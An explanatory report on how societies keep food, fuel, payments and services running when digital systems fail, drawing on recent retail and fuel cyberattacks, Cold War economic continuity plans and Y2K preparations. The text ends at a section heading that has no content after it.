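# National preparedness programmes for running society without digital systems

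## What does it mean to run a society without digital systems?

Running a society without digital systems means keeping people fed, supplied, paid and cared for while the computers and networks that normally organise this work are down. A cyberattack, a storm, a war or a software fault could cause such an emergency. Governments prepare by holding reserves and arranging fallbacks. A fallback is a slower way of providing a service when its normal digital system is unavailable, such as a paper order form, a banknote or a valve turned by hand.

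During the Cold War, several governments, including the United States, planned how to run what remained of the economy after a nuclear attack. In the late 1990s, governments and companies repaired software that might misread the year 2000 and wrote contingency plans in case the repairs failed. A US law of January 2021 requires the president to plan for continuity of the economy. *After the Attack* (Harvey and Montgomery, 2023) describes this as maintaining and restoring the economy after a devastating attack or disaster. Sweden has total defence, a joint system of military and civil defence that gives duties to agencies, municipalities, companies and residents. Finland has security of supply, a system for keeping critical goods, production and services available in serious disruptions and war.

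What these programmes try to protect is easier to see in one basket of food and one tank of fuel.

### A basket of food

Software normally uses till records and stock counts to decide how much bread, milk, frozen peas and rice a distribution warehouse sends to each shop. When a cyberattack in April 2025 cut the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) off from some of its systems, its sandwich supplier Greencore went back to pen and paper, according to the BBC's *M&S supplier resorts to pen and paper after cyber attack* (2025). Greencore no longer had detailed forecasts, so it sent a fifth more food, put on extra shifts and lorries, and lent a few of its own staff to important London shops. M&S later recorded a significant rise in food markdowns and waste, which Computer Weekly's *M&S profits tumble after cyber attack* (2025) attributes to allocating stock by hand.

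Workers also have to retrieve goods from warehouses. *What happens during a blackout*, a 2011 study for the German parliament by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, describes warehouse shelves up to 30 metres high that electric trucks and retrieval machines serve. Without power, people with trolleys can reach only the bottom of these shelves, and the goods above are undamaged but out of reach. Even with power, staff need to know where each pallet is, and that record is usually kept in the warehouse software.

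Many shops now connect their refrigerators to the internet. In October 2026 attackers took remote control of refrigeration in hundreds of French shops. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, and the shops threw out their fresh and frozen goods (Leicester and Corder, 2026, *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing as stores scramble to restock*). One chain, Intermarché, estimated that it lost tens of millions of euros in a day.

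To sell goods, a shop needs a price, a working cash register and a way to take money. In July 2021 the Swedish chain Coop still had food, light and staff in its shops, but it lost its registers when ransomware (software that locks systems until the victim pays) spread through an American IT supplier. Coop closed more than half of its 800 shops on the first day, according to the BBC's *Swedish Coop supermarkets shut due to US ransomware cyber-attack*. ESM Magazine reports that all 800 were closed by the Saturday and that all had reopened by 9 July.

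Card payments depend on telecommunications. Harvey and Montgomery write that after Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, cards stopped working and local banks' orders for cash rose by 700 per cent. The Federal Reserve flew in banknotes but had trouble moving them over washed-out roads. Some cards allow offline payment, which works without contacting the bank at the time, but someone must usually settle the debt later.

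### A tank of fuel

Road tankers load diesel for cars and lorries at depots. On 29 January 2022 a cyberattack hit the storage company Oiltanking and left its 11 German terminals operating at limited capacity. Traders told S&P Global Platts (2022) that many tankers could not load because loading was largely automated. Loading was not expected to resume for at least twelve days, and the disruption spread to six or more terminals around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp, according to Argus Media's *Cyberattack drives up European product margins*. Computer Weekly (2022) reported that Germany's tank storage association was calm because other suppliers should be able to fill the gap. That reassurance is reasonable when an attack hits one company, but it does not hold if the other suppliers are down too.

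A fuel depot can load tankers by hand to a limited extent. Petermann and colleagues note that most German petrol and diesel is stored in above-ground tanks, so gravity can fill a tanker when the pumps stop. Staff still have to know which valve to open, measure how much fuel leaves, and confirm that the driver is allowed to take it.

In 2012, an attack wiped or destroyed 35,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Oil production continued, but the company could not process payments, so it turned tank trucks away. Only after 17 days did it start giving fuel away to keep the country supplied. This account comes from CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), which relies largely on one former security adviser. The company did not respond to a request to confirm it.

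Petrol stations use electronic gauges to measure how much fuel is left in their underground tanks. In June 2026 eight US federal agencies warned of active attacks on these gauges, which in the United States are often connected to the internet without a password, according to Clubic's *Les hackers s'attaquent désormais aux réservoirs de carburant* (2026). The older method is to measure the fuel with a dipstick and record the level in a logbook.

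A fuel pump needs electricity, control software and usually a payment link. Cyberattacks in Iran have disrupted different parts of this system. In October 2021, an attack disabled the cards that entitle Iranians to subsidised fuel at all 4,300 stations. Many drivers could still buy fuel, but only at the regular price, which was more than double the subsidised one, according to USIP's *Israel-Iran Cyber War, Gas Station Attack*. In December 2023, another attack disrupted about 70 per cent of stations, and some operated their pumps manually, according to The Record's *Iran confirms nationwide cyberattack on gas stations*.

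The table lists what a workable fallback would need at each step.

| Step | Normally needs | Staff | Paper | Stock | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what each shop gets | Software, sales data, telecoms | Order clerks | Order forms, past sales | Surplus to cover bad guesses | A manager free to set quantities |
| Fetching goods in the warehouse | Power, software, location data | Extra pickers | Printed stock map | Goods within reach, generator fuel | Leave to work longer shifts |
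| Driving to the shop | Fuel, telecoms, route data | Drivers, dispatchers | Delivery lists, road maps | Diesel | Priority for fuel, leave to drive on Sundays |
| Keeping food cold | Power, trustworthy controls | Someone on site day and night | Temperature log | Tins and dry goods to sell instead | The right to discard food |
| Selling food | Power, till software, price data | More cashiers | Price list, receipt book | Manual tills, torches | Leave to trade without the usual records |
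| Taking payment | Telecoms, bank systems | Cash couriers | Credit slips | Notes and coins | A rule on who bears unpaid debts |
| Loading the fuel tanker | Power, automated controls | Operators who know the valves | Loading tickets | Fuel stored above the vehicle | An order releasing reserves |
| Supplying the petrol station | Gauge data, telecoms | Someone to dip the tank | Stock log | A margin in the station's tank | A rule on which stations come first |
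| Filling the vehicle | Power, pump software, payment link | Attendants | Sales log | Generator and its fuel | A rule on price and limits |

A company can buy most of what it needs to work without digital systems in advance. Giving employees the authority to act is harder, because someone has to do it before the phones fail, and an employee who is unsure whether the rules allow giving petrol away will reasonably wait. If CNNMoney's account is right, Saudi Aramco had fuel from the first day of its outage but didn't decide to give it away until the seventeenth.

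### Four kinds of failure

A short outage ends before supplies run out. The systems and their data are intact afterwards, and in the meantime a shop can get by on cash and torches or close. The week Coop lost is near the upper end of how long a short outage lasts.

Digital systems that have been destroyed can't simply be switched back on. According to CNNMoney, Saudi Aramco sent people to factories in Southeast Asia to buy 50,000 hard drives, paid extra to get them ahead of other buyers, and needed five months to bring its network back. Meanwhile, its staff used typewriters and fax machines. One very rich company can recover this way, but a hundred companies that needed the same drives in the same week could not all do so, and their paper systems would have to last longer.

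When data becomes unreliable, every screen may still look normal. In July 2026 a campaign urged people to falsify Russian fuel maps by marking full stations as empty and closed ones as open, according to SC Media's *Ukrainians reportedly manipulate Russian fuel maps through coordinated online participation* (2026). They could do this without breaking into any system. Before staff can fall back on counting the stock themselves, someone must notice the error and order them to stop using a system that appears to work.

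Repeated disruption means systems return and then fail again. The French cybersecurity agency thought the refrigerator attacks were "likely still underway" while shops were already restocking. Three weeks later, a new wave hit supermarket refrigeration in several European countries (Bhowmik, 2026, *European supermarket fridges hit by new cyber attacks*). Shops then have to choose between leaving cabinets empty and filling them with food they may lose. Staff cannot stand down from the fallback, and reserves may not refill between attacks. An AI-driven cyber campaign, in which AI systems do most of the work of attacking many targets, could take this form.

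Real cases do not always fit a single category. The grocery group Ahold Delhaize took systems offline in October 2026 to protect them. Its stores stayed open, but warehouses, online orders and in-store pricing were disrupted. Martin (2026), in *Cyber incident hits grocery stores in US, Netherlands and Belgium*, could not tell whether the incident or the precautions had caused the disruption. The company was still restoring services more than a week later, according to Arghire (2026), in *Ahold Delhaize Restoring Services Disrupted by Cyberattack*.

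### Losing power and losing computing

A blackout also stops computers once batteries and generators run down, so tills and card readers fail just as they would in a digital outage. Petermann and colleagues followed a German blackout scenario hour by hour. In the first two hours, shops without generators turn customers away. Between two and eight hours, they reopen with manual tills and torches, and after that they open only in daylight. Shelves empty within two to five days. The food figures come largely from a 2005 survey of eight companies, so current figures may well differ.

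When computing fails but the power stays on, shops keep their lights and, normally, their cold storage. Ordering and card payment may be disrupted as badly as in a blackout. Fuel supply can fail at a different point. In a blackout, the depot can load fuel by gravity, but the petrol station's pumps don't work. Hurricane Sandy had a similar effect in the north-eastern United States in 2012. The National Petroleum Council's *Enhancing Emergency Preparedness for Natural Disasters* (2014) records that the storm cut power widely and interrupted local fuel distribution but did not affect energy production. In a computing failure, the station has power, but the automated depot may stop working.

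Losing control of a machine can also be worse than losing power to it. A German cold store holds its temperature for around 24 hours without electricity, while the French refrigerators heated up even though they still had power.

The two failures can also cause each other, since an attack on a grid operator's computers can cut off electricity, and engineers need communications to restore it.

### Days of cover and buffer duration

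The usual measure of a reserve is days of cover, which is the stock divided by normal daily use. The German warehouses in the 2005 survey held an average of 22 days of frozen food, 5 of refrigerated, 4 of fresh and 18 of everything else.

Emergencies change daily use, though, and they change how fast anyone can get at the stock. Buffer duration allows for this: it is how long a reserve or fallback can sustain a stated level of service under stated conditions. Suppose a depot holds 600,000 litres of diesel and normally sells 100,000 a day. It has six days of cover. If frightened drivers push sales to 150,000 litres, the tanks are dry in four days. If officials hold sales to 40,000 litres, for ambulances, food lorries and hospital generators, the same diesel lasts 15 days. If 20,000 litres a day still arrive, it lasts 30, because

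buffer duration = stock ÷ (daily use − daily resupply)

whenever use is larger than resupply.

If the loading system is down and staff can load only 25,000 litres a day by hand, the depot misses the 40,000-litre target on the first day, even though it has fuel for weeks. Its buffer duration for that level of service is zero. The German warehouses had a similar problem, with 18 days of dry goods but emergency power that lasted about 34 hours on average. Petermann and colleagues expect that warehouses in the blackout area would generally stop work within two days.

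### An essential minimum and a full recovery

The 40,000 litres in the example represent an essential minimum, the level of supply needed to keep people alive and maintain public order. For a household, this minimum consists of essential goods, mainly food, medicine and fuel, that it cannot do without for long. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the equivalent for a state the "Minimum Viable State". Under this Estonian doctrine, governments should identify the handful of functions whose loss would harm life, the financial system, public order or the workings of the state, and rehearse a fallback for each.

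Restoring the normal economy is a much larger job. Companies have to rebuild systems, enter weeks of paper records, settle what everyone owes and resume making goods that weren't essential during the emergency. M&S kept selling food by hand, with gaps on the shelves, but its website closed and its half-year pre-tax profit fell from £391.9 million to £3.4 million. Harvey and Montgomery make the same distinction for governments. They say existing US plans deal mainly with saving lives, and that Congress wanted continuity of the economy planning to add national economic recovery.

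How long a society can live on the minimum depends partly on how it shares what it has. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models food supply during long power cuts, with Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as its case study. It found that after a cyberattack on the US grid, equitable distribution might prevent famine despite serious disruption. Recovery took a year in the scenario of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area, and widespread famine could follow.

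## How did Cold War governments plan to run the economy after a nuclear attack?

In the 1950s American officials planned both to keep the survivors of a nuclear attack alive and to restart an economy that had lost many of its largest cities. The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization set out the framework in its *National plan for civil defense and defense mobilization* (1958), a 32-page loose-leaf document to which it added detailed annexes. An annex of November 1960 dealt with money, prices and rationing. The following March the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the US central bank's regional banks, sent a copy to banks in and around Texas with its circular *Emergency Banking Regulation No. 1* (1961). The Office of Emergency Planning's *The National Plan for Emergency Preparedness* (1964) replaced the 1958 plan and its annexes but kept most of the economic measures.

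Cold War planners wanted to keep ordinary money, wages and shops going, under tight control, in areas with little bomb damage. They rejected barter, scrip (substitute money) and a moneyless economy run by police. They expected heavily damaged areas to have no working money economy at first.

### What the planners expected to survive

The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization's *Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus* (1959) describes the United States after a crippling surprise attack. 48 million people are dead or dying, 12 million more are injured but may recover, and about 120 million are unhurt. Hospital beds fall from 1.6 million to roughly 100,000. Food is generally adequate because large stocks of grain and livestock survive, but some areas go short because many wholesale warehouses were in the cities that were hit. Coal-fired power stations have fuel for at least 30 to 60 days, but many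 of their power lines are down.

The planners concluded from this that the survivors could eventually recover, because the attack would hit a larger share of the population than of the goods. They expected officials to need months to find out which broken links were holding up production, and many more months to repair them. The Office of Emergency Planning reasoned in much the same way in 1964, but warned that surviving goods would rarely be where people most needed them.

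The D-Minus scenario also covers towns that were not bombed. Their shops and factories are intact, but payments have nearly stopped because the banks and businesses they dealt with elsewhere are gone. This is the part of the plan that most resembles a computer failure.

The planners knew that these working assumptions were weak. The Office of Emergency Planning said accurate prediction was impossible. In 1958 officials were still asking whether to keep assuming that no further attacks would follow the first massive one, according to the State Department's *Briefing Note for 380th NSC Meeting*. In Plan D-Minus, a year later, planners allowed for further attacks but expected them to be lighter.

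### Five days without shopping

The first economic order would freeze prices, wages, salaries and rents. A second would stop shops from selling food, fuel and other essential consumer items for at least five days. The 1964 version made exceptions for essential local users, food about to spoil and prescription medicines.

Local officials would use the five-day ban to count what the shops held, estimate what more would arrive, register residents and hand out ration cards. Strict rationing would follow, even in places that seemed to have plenty. Officials could not set a ration until they knew how much food there was and how many people had to share it, and the ban would stop panic buying from changing the stock while they counted. It relied on people having several days of food at home. State and local authorities could shorten or extend the ban, depending on how ready they were.

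Planners preferred to leave factories to ordinary contracts as long as these met urgent needs. If contracts fell short, the Commerce Department would use priority allocation, an official ranking of which users get scarce goods or services first. Suppliers would have to fill designated orders before any others. The Agriculture Department had the same job for food, and the Interior Department for fuel and electricity. If the departments' demands conflicted, the Office of Emergency Planning would decide. The aim was to restart essential production before stocks ran out. Plan D-Minus also included draft powers to requisition property, seize plants and control employment.

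In *A well-regulated apocalypse*, Lefkowitz describes standby regulations that the government compiled in 1965, including rules for transport. Railways would stop carrying most freight into attacked areas for 48 hours, and lorries would stop for 72. After that, each load would need approval. Military, atomic energy and civil defence cargo would take priority over food and medical supplies.

### Orders drafted before the attack

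Planners assumed that federal headquarters could not run the economy at first, even from relocation sites outside Washington. State governors would administer price and rent controls and rationing, while the Labor Department's regional offices would control wages. The civil defence office's regional directors would coordinate the federal staff in their area. If a state could not or would not carry out essential functions, federal officials could take them over. The planners accepted that the national economy might temporarily split into regional ones. A new federal agency would gradually take over the controls.

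Officials wrote emergency orders in advance. Plan D-Minus sorts draft proclamations and executive orders into those the president should consider in the first hour, those for the first day, and those to hold in reserve. Agencies kept numbered copies at their relocation sites. Each order had a code word, and the list of code words was stored separately in a sealed envelope. Once the president had signed an order, officials could send its code word, even over a bad telephone line, to tell an agency which document in its safe was now in force.

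Secrecy hindered these preparations. Agencies could not copy the orders before the president signed them, and those without secure storage received no copies in advance. An agency could issue its own instructions in the same words only if it did not mention the plan. Lefkowitz also found that most of the 21 chapters in the 1965 collection of regulations were empty when it was first published.

### Keeping the banks open

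Treasury Secretary Robert Anderson signed Emergency Banking Regulation No. 1 on 10 January 1961. It would take effect automatically after an attack on the United States, so bankers would not have to contact Washington for permission to act under it.

Every bank that could open had to keep its regular hours. A bank that lost its building could move to another building, and banks could agree to do each other's work. To stay open, they could borrow from one another and from the Federal Reserve without the usual legal restrictions.

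Customers could withdraw cash only for the purposes and in the amounts for which people customarily used it, and a bank had to refuse anyone it suspected of hoarding. They could transfer money from pre-attack balances only for essential living costs, taxes, payrolls, vital war or reconstruction costs, and pre-attack debts. A new loan needed written certification that it was for one of these purposes, other than paying pre-attack debts. Banks also had to keep every cheque of $1,000 or more, or a photograph of both sides, until federal officials released it.

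The limits were partly meant to prevent inflation. Bombs destroy goods but leave many bank balances on the books, so people would have the same money to spend on far fewer goods. The limits would have been difficult to enforce because a cashier could hardly check whether a customer would really spend $50 on groceries. Anderson conceded that the regulation would depend heavily on the knowledge and judgement of bank managers.

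So that staff would not have to wait for permission, one clause allowed any director, officer or employee then doing that part of the bank's work to make the decision if nobody with the proper authority was present. People who acted in good faith would not be liable, except under contracts.

The January 1962 rules, which Lefkowitz also summarises, gave the regional Reserve Banks similar freedom. A surviving Reserve Bank could take over the functions of one that had shut down. A commercial bank that could no longer raise money on reasonable terms could pay other banks with interest-free promissory notes secured on its US government bonds, and those banks had to accept them. Such rules apparently remained in place after the 1960s, since a partly redacted list in the Reagan Library (2026) includes separate sets of banking regulations for before and after an attack.

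### A cheque on a bank that no longer exists

Banks would be of little use after an attack if the records of who owned what were lost. By 1959 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas was sending copies of critical records from its four offices to storage centres every day (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 1959). The records mainly covered the balances that commercial banks held with it and the securities it kept for them. The bank also planned to operate from these centres if it lost its Dallas office.

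The Reserve Bank had also divided its district into 17 emergency clearing groups, each with one or more commercial banks as its agent. Banks would settle cheques drawn on other banks in the same city in the usual way. They would bundle most other cheques and send them to their group's agent, which would forward them to the banks that owed the money. The Reserve Bank would credit and debit the amounts on its own books.

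The hardest case was a cheque on a bank that had been bombed. Suppose a shopkeeper in Waco pays in a $200 cheque from a customer whose bank, in Houston, is now rubble. If the Waco bank had arranged in advance to hold such cheques, it would:

1. microfilm the cheque and lock it away with others on the same Houston bank;
2. report the total to the Reserve Bank's relocation office;
3. receive $200 in its account with the Reserve Bank.

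The cheque would go to the Houston bank for payment if it reopened, or to whoever was winding the bank up if it never did. In both cases the Waco bank would keep its $200, unless the cheque turned out to be bad for an ordinary reason, such as an empty account. In effect the Reserve Bank would carry the debt so that trade in Waco could continue.

The duplicates could prove how much the Reserve Bank owed the Houston bank, but not how much the Houston bank owed each of its customers. Proving those debts required the Houston bank's own copies. Federal agencies had appointed an advisory committee on the preparedness of commercial banks in August 1956 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies have appointed an Advisory Committee on Commercial Bank Preparedness*, 1956), but the Dallas plan still left each bank to protect its own records.

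### Cash at Culpeper, food in Britain

In 1968 the Federal Reserve's governing board approved a large emergency stock of banknotes at Culpeper, Virginia, for Reserve Banks in the eastern United States. The Federal Reserve staff memo *Shipments of currency to Culpeper* proposed to start filling the vault once the telephone line to the guards had an alarm. The staff had not yet worked out the details of military help or obtained a protected line to the state police, but they judged the risk too small to justify more delay. The memo dates from 6 February 1970, according to Notes on the Crises' *The Federal Reserve Has Created an Entire Page Dedicated to My Successful FOIA Requests* (2025).

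The vault was in a bunker about 70 miles from Washington, dedicated on 10 December 1969. Brookings' *The Federal Reserve's Communications and Records Center (Culpeper, Virginia)* says it held several billion dollars in cash, including many $2 notes, stacked on pallets nine feet high until 1988. Senator William Proxmire spoke of about $4 billion in 1976, according to Virginia Places' *Mount Pony*, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Mount Pony* gives $1 billion. The amount may have changed over the years, or one of the figures may be wrong.

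The planners expected many survivors, though Proxmire called the store "a huge subterranean mattress" and joked that only a few radioactive officials would be left to spend the money. Shared among the 120 million unhurt people in the D-Minus scenario, $4 billion comes to about $33 each, which might have kept small purchases going but could not have replaced bank deposits. Delivery was a more serious problem, because someone had to move the notes from one hillside in Virginia to banks as far away as the Mississippi. The Federal Reserve later struggled to move cash across Puerto Rico after a single hurricane.

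Britain stockpiled food for survivors, as Sweden did on a larger scale. The British government kept basics such as flour, sugar, fats and biscuits in depots around the country. This food would have been useful even if every bank stayed shut, but it had to be stored and regularly replaced. The government disposed of it in the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War had removed the threat that justified the expense.

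### Were these "fantasy documents"?

The sociologist Lee Clarke thinks that plans of this kind were never likely to work. *Mission Improbable* (Clarke, 1999) examines plans for rebuilding after nuclear war, along with plans for nuclear meltdowns and giant oil spills. Organisations have no experience of such disasters, so they extrapolate from smaller ones. For example, the plan for a huge oil spill in an Alaskan sound relied on guesses based on earlier clean-ups, most of which had failed. Clarke calls the results "fantasy documents", which have no chance of success but reassure the public and the organisations themselves that somebody is in control. Clarke concludes that society would be safer if organisations admitted their limits.

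Much in the American plans fits this description. Price freezes and ration cards came from the Second World War, when the country's cities were intact. In 1958 officials were asking whether the programme still relied too much on that war, according to the State Department's briefing note. Another example is the order for banks to keep regular hours after a hypothetical attack with 48 million deaths.

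A defender of the plans could argue that parts of them would have been useful even if the whole had failed. If the clearing groups had never worked, a cashier in an undamaged town would still have had legal protection for an honest decision, and a bank would still have had its copied ledgers. The planners also expected officials to use some measures in lesser emergencies. This is a good argument for stockpiles and for powers that people know they have, but a much weaker one for an order in a sealed safe. The Dallas Reserve Bank sent its rules to every bank in the district and asked staff to study them, so the rules could have helped even if Washington had been destroyed. Clarke's criticism still applies to the reassurance the plans gave, because a government that believes it has solved the problem may stop buying what it would need.

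### What carries over to a computer failure

A country whose computers failed would benefit from powers that begin automatically, protection for employees who act in good faith, and a central bank that credits claims nobody can yet collect. A modern version of the Waco arrangement would let a shop's bank treat an unconfirmed payment as money while somebody else carried the risk.

The paper-based system would be harder to restore today. In 1960 clerks already sorted cheques by hand and kept ledgers, so the emergency system was largely the normal one, run by fewer people from a different building. A cheque was also a signed record of the debt that existed outside the bank that had to pay it. Most card payments leave no comparable record in the shop. The shift to electronic systems had already begun even at Culpeper, where the bunker that held the banknotes also housed seven computers central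 to the country's electronic money transfers.

Daily copies protect records from a bomb because everyone knows when the bomb fell. But if an intruder has been quietly altering balances for a month, a month of copies may contain false figures. Cold War planners also relied on undamaged areas to help damaged ones, whereas a fault in widely used software can disable every region at once. However, a computer failure leaves most people alive and the roads, farms and warehouses standing, so far more of the economy survives to be restarted.

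The Office of Emergency Planning also thought the nuclear exchange might be relatively brief, with survival and recovery taking several years, so a count of the surviving stock would stay roughly right. A country might bear a five-day ban on sales once, but if its digital systems kept failing every few weeks, officials would have to repeat the ban each time or ration from outdated counts.

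## What did preparing for the year 2000 computer problem show?

Four decades after the first Cold War plans, governments prepared for an emergency that might stop computers but would leave people, roads and warehouses unharmed. Computers were at risk because their software stored years as two digits, which made 2000 look the same as 1900, as the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, explained. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, programmers in the 1950s and 1960s used two digits because computer memory was expensive. They expected newer software to replace theirs before the format caused problems, but the practice lasted for decades.

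Suppose a program works out the age of a pensioner born in 1930. In 1999 it subtracts 30 from 99 and gets 69. In 2000 it subtracts 30 from 0 and gets minus 30. It may then reject the claim, pay the wrong amount or crash.

Most computer faults affect one organisation at a time, so others can help. The year 2000 problem could affect many at once, because their programs stored years as two digits. A spare machine running the same program would fail too. An organisation that had repaired all its own software could still receive bad data from a bank that hadn't, or lose its telephone lines.

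### A national rehearsal

In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen, with a member from each executive department. It set up more than 25 working groups for sectors such as electricity and finance. Congress limited the liability of companies that in good faith shared information about their readiness. In May 1997 only 21 per cent of the major federal agencies' most important systems could handle the new date, but by December 1999 the figure was 99.9 per cent, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

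Agencies were slower to plan for repairs that failed. In March 1998 several still intended to write contingency plans only if their repairs fell behind schedule, as GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) recalls. The audit office wanted everyone to have a plan, and it published a guide, GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), that August. Each agency should assume that it had lost all its mission-critical systems. For each core task it should then:

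1. define the minimum acceptable output, and how soon to restore it;
2. choose an automated, partly automated or manual replacement;
3. set a trigger for starting the replacement;
4. test whether staff could do the work and keep proper records.

Agencies often had to start setting up a replacement for a computer system early. If the work took eight months, the agency should start by 30 April 1999 to leave time for testing, perhaps before it knew whether its repairs had worked. GAO considered manual replacement undesirable because an agency would normally have to hire and train extra people.

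A second guide, GAO's *Y2K Computing Challenge* (1999), covered the days around midnight on 31 December. It advised agencies to open command centres, decide who would be on duty or on call, write down the order in which to test equipment, and rehearse with emergency radios or phones in case the power and public networks failed. The earlier guide had suggested switching off all of an agency's computers on the Friday and restarting them in stages on the Saturday.

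The government also needed to know what was failing. President Clinton created the Information Coordination Center in June 1999, and about 175 to 200 people staffed it over the new year. According to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen, 2000), agencies, states and industry bodies reported to it twice a day from 28 December to 7 January, marking their services green for normal, yellow for reduced or red for badly reduced. About 750 localities also sent reports. Staff followed up rumours too, including a false internet report that a hospital dispensing system was faulty.

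The Center had no authority to make decisions, but senior officials from many agencies worked there and could have acted quickly. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), says that emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty together ahead of a single hazard for the first time. They practised gathering reports, but so little failed that they never had to choose which broken services to help first.

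Officials did not publicly expect a collapse. Koskinen told Congress in November 1999 that the basic infrastructure would hold, though "not every system will be fixed", according to the Office of International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999).

### Cash that stayed in the vaults

People who feared that cards and cash machines would stop working could all have withdrawn cash at once. In 1998 the Federal Reserve ordered an extra $50 billion in new currency, according to ATM Marketplace's *Fed offers banks Y2K loans* (2002). This raised the stock in government vaults from the usual $150 billion to $200 billion, as Computerworld's *Y2K* (2000) reported.

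The Federal Reserve sent about $80 billion to banks in the last quarter of 1999, compared with $23 billion a year earlier. No run followed, and most of the extra money stayed in bank vaults. In January banks began returning about $70 billion, according to Deseret News' *No big dash for cash so funds head to Fed* (2000). The difference of about $10 billion is a rough estimate of how much the public withdrew. It comes to about $36 for each American, and some of it was for ordinary holiday shopping.

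Banks might also stop lending to one another over the new year, so the Federal Reserve opened a Special Liquidity Facility from 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000, as the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States* describes. A sound bank could borrow as much as its collateral allowed, without first showing that it had tried other lenders. It had to pay 1.5 percentage points more than the Federal Reserve's target interest rate, so that banks would still arrange private loans where they could. Most commenters on the proposal wanted a lower rate, and some feared that banks would delay borrowing until they were in serious trouble.

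Few banks needed the money. Borrowing peaked at $1.2 billion on 30 December, and fewer than a dozen banks asked for special loans over the last weekend of the year. The Federal Reserve also sold securities dealers options to borrow from it around the new year. It sold $481 billion of these options, and no dealer used one, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity*.

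These measures may have worked even though they were little used. Sundaresan and Wang found that the measures reduced the premium investors paid for government debt because it was easy to sell, a sign that investors were less afraid of running short of cash. Officials at the New York Reserve Bank thought the lending facility had calmed markets mainly through its announcement. But a promise of cash can stop a panic only while people believe that banks can deliver it, so it would do much less for a country whose payment systems had failed.

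### What failed on and after 1 January

American electricity, telephone, water and banking services kept running. The most serious federal failure that Willemssen describes was in a satellite intelligence system, whose ground station stopped processing data shortly after midnight Greenwich time. The Defense Department used backup procedures at a reduced level until 3 January. At eight airports, systems that warn of dangerous shifts in wind failed for up to 2 hours and 12 minutes. These systems had no backup, so the failure could have disrupted flights in bad weather.

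The most widespread problem was with card payments. More than 7,000 small merchants and mail-order firms had not upgraded their card software, although the supplier said it had warned them in February 1999. Their systems charged customers twice, producing over 470,000 duplicate transactions. Card companies stopped settling payments for these merchants until they upgraded.

Some repairs caused new problems. According to the Senate committee, changes to a billing system in Manatee County, Florida, delayed correct water bills for 20,000 customers by a month. The committee also lists an emergency telephone system in Charlotte, North Carolina, that broke down during testing on 29 December.

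A few organisations did have to use fallbacks. The table gives examples from Willemssen.

| Place | What was not working | Fallback | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam | Computers for food stamps, Medicaid and other welfare programmes | Processing by hand | No end date reported |
| Navajo Nation | Seven of eight police dispatch servers | Dispatching by hand | Until repairs, finished by 19 January |
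| Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people | A bank's link for receiving payment files | Diskettes sent by overnight mail | About three days |
| Grenada | Customs computers | Paper-based or other manual work | Until a planned replacement on 30 January |
| Kazakhstan | Controls at a power station | Manual control of 250 devices in each unit | At least six days |

Grenada reported that its manual customs system was "just as efficient", while Kazakhstan reported "certain difficulties" with running power stations manually. This difference is plausible because power stations need constant adjustment, whereas customs checks can be delayed.

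Russia prepared far less than the United States. According to *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (Hoffman and King, 2000), it spent next to nothing and still had an almost seamless new year. The Senate committee lists Russian telephone failures, malfunctions in a nuclear plant's management system and a boiler pump failure that left 8,900 people in the far east without heat. The committee could not verify each incident or confirm that the date fault had caused it. Even if all the incidents were genuine, they fell far short of a national breakdown.

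### Success or wasted money?

The United States spent about $100 billion on preparations, including roughly $8.5 billion by the federal government. The Senate committee judged this spending necessary, given what experts knew in 1998 and early 1999. A dozen executives and technology staff interviewed by Hoffman and King also denied overspending, though they were defending their own side's decisions. Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) reports that Tom Giammo, a former GAO official, thought agencies had acted on emotion and that proper risk management would have saved considerable time and money.

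Both sides could be partly right, because the threat could have been real even if some of the spending was unnecessary. Some early estimates were far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent. Companies that replaced chips because of the early figure probably wasted money, but they couldn't have known that without the tests.

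Russia's quiet new year is good evidence against the most alarming predictions for unprepared countries, but much weaker evidence that the United States could have done as little. Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs (2000) that developing countries relied less on digital technology and could apply lessons learned elsewhere. The Senate committee adds that late starters made many repairs in the last two months of 1999 and that multinational companies pushed their host countries to prepare. Some organisations set their clocks back, and others switched to manual work or kept extra staff on standby. A country could therefore do quite a lot without a large budget.

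Reports of few or no incidents are also an imperfect guide to what happened, because companies had no reason to publicise their mistakes. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international coordination centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

The American merchants offer a better comparison than Russia because they worked in the same country and used the same card software as merchants who had upgraded. Their double charges show that the fault was real and that the upgrade mattered. Some firms could still have waited without much harm, since card companies had corrected the vast majority of the duplicates by 26 January. But those companies were dealing with a few thousand small merchants while the banks and telephones worked, and nobody knows how they would have managed if these services had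 failed too.

Repairing the systems that everyone else depended on was probably worth the money, but nobody has shown that all $100 billion was well spent. Part of it paid for new equipment that organisations would eventually have bought anyway, so the true cost of the date fault is unclear. A good study would compare similar firms that spent different amounts. The National Academies noted that researchers did surprisingly little analysis after 1 January 2000, probably because so many people thought the problem was a nonevent or a hoax. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* criticises the Senate committee for avoiding any deep inquiry into value for money.

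### How a cyberattack would differ

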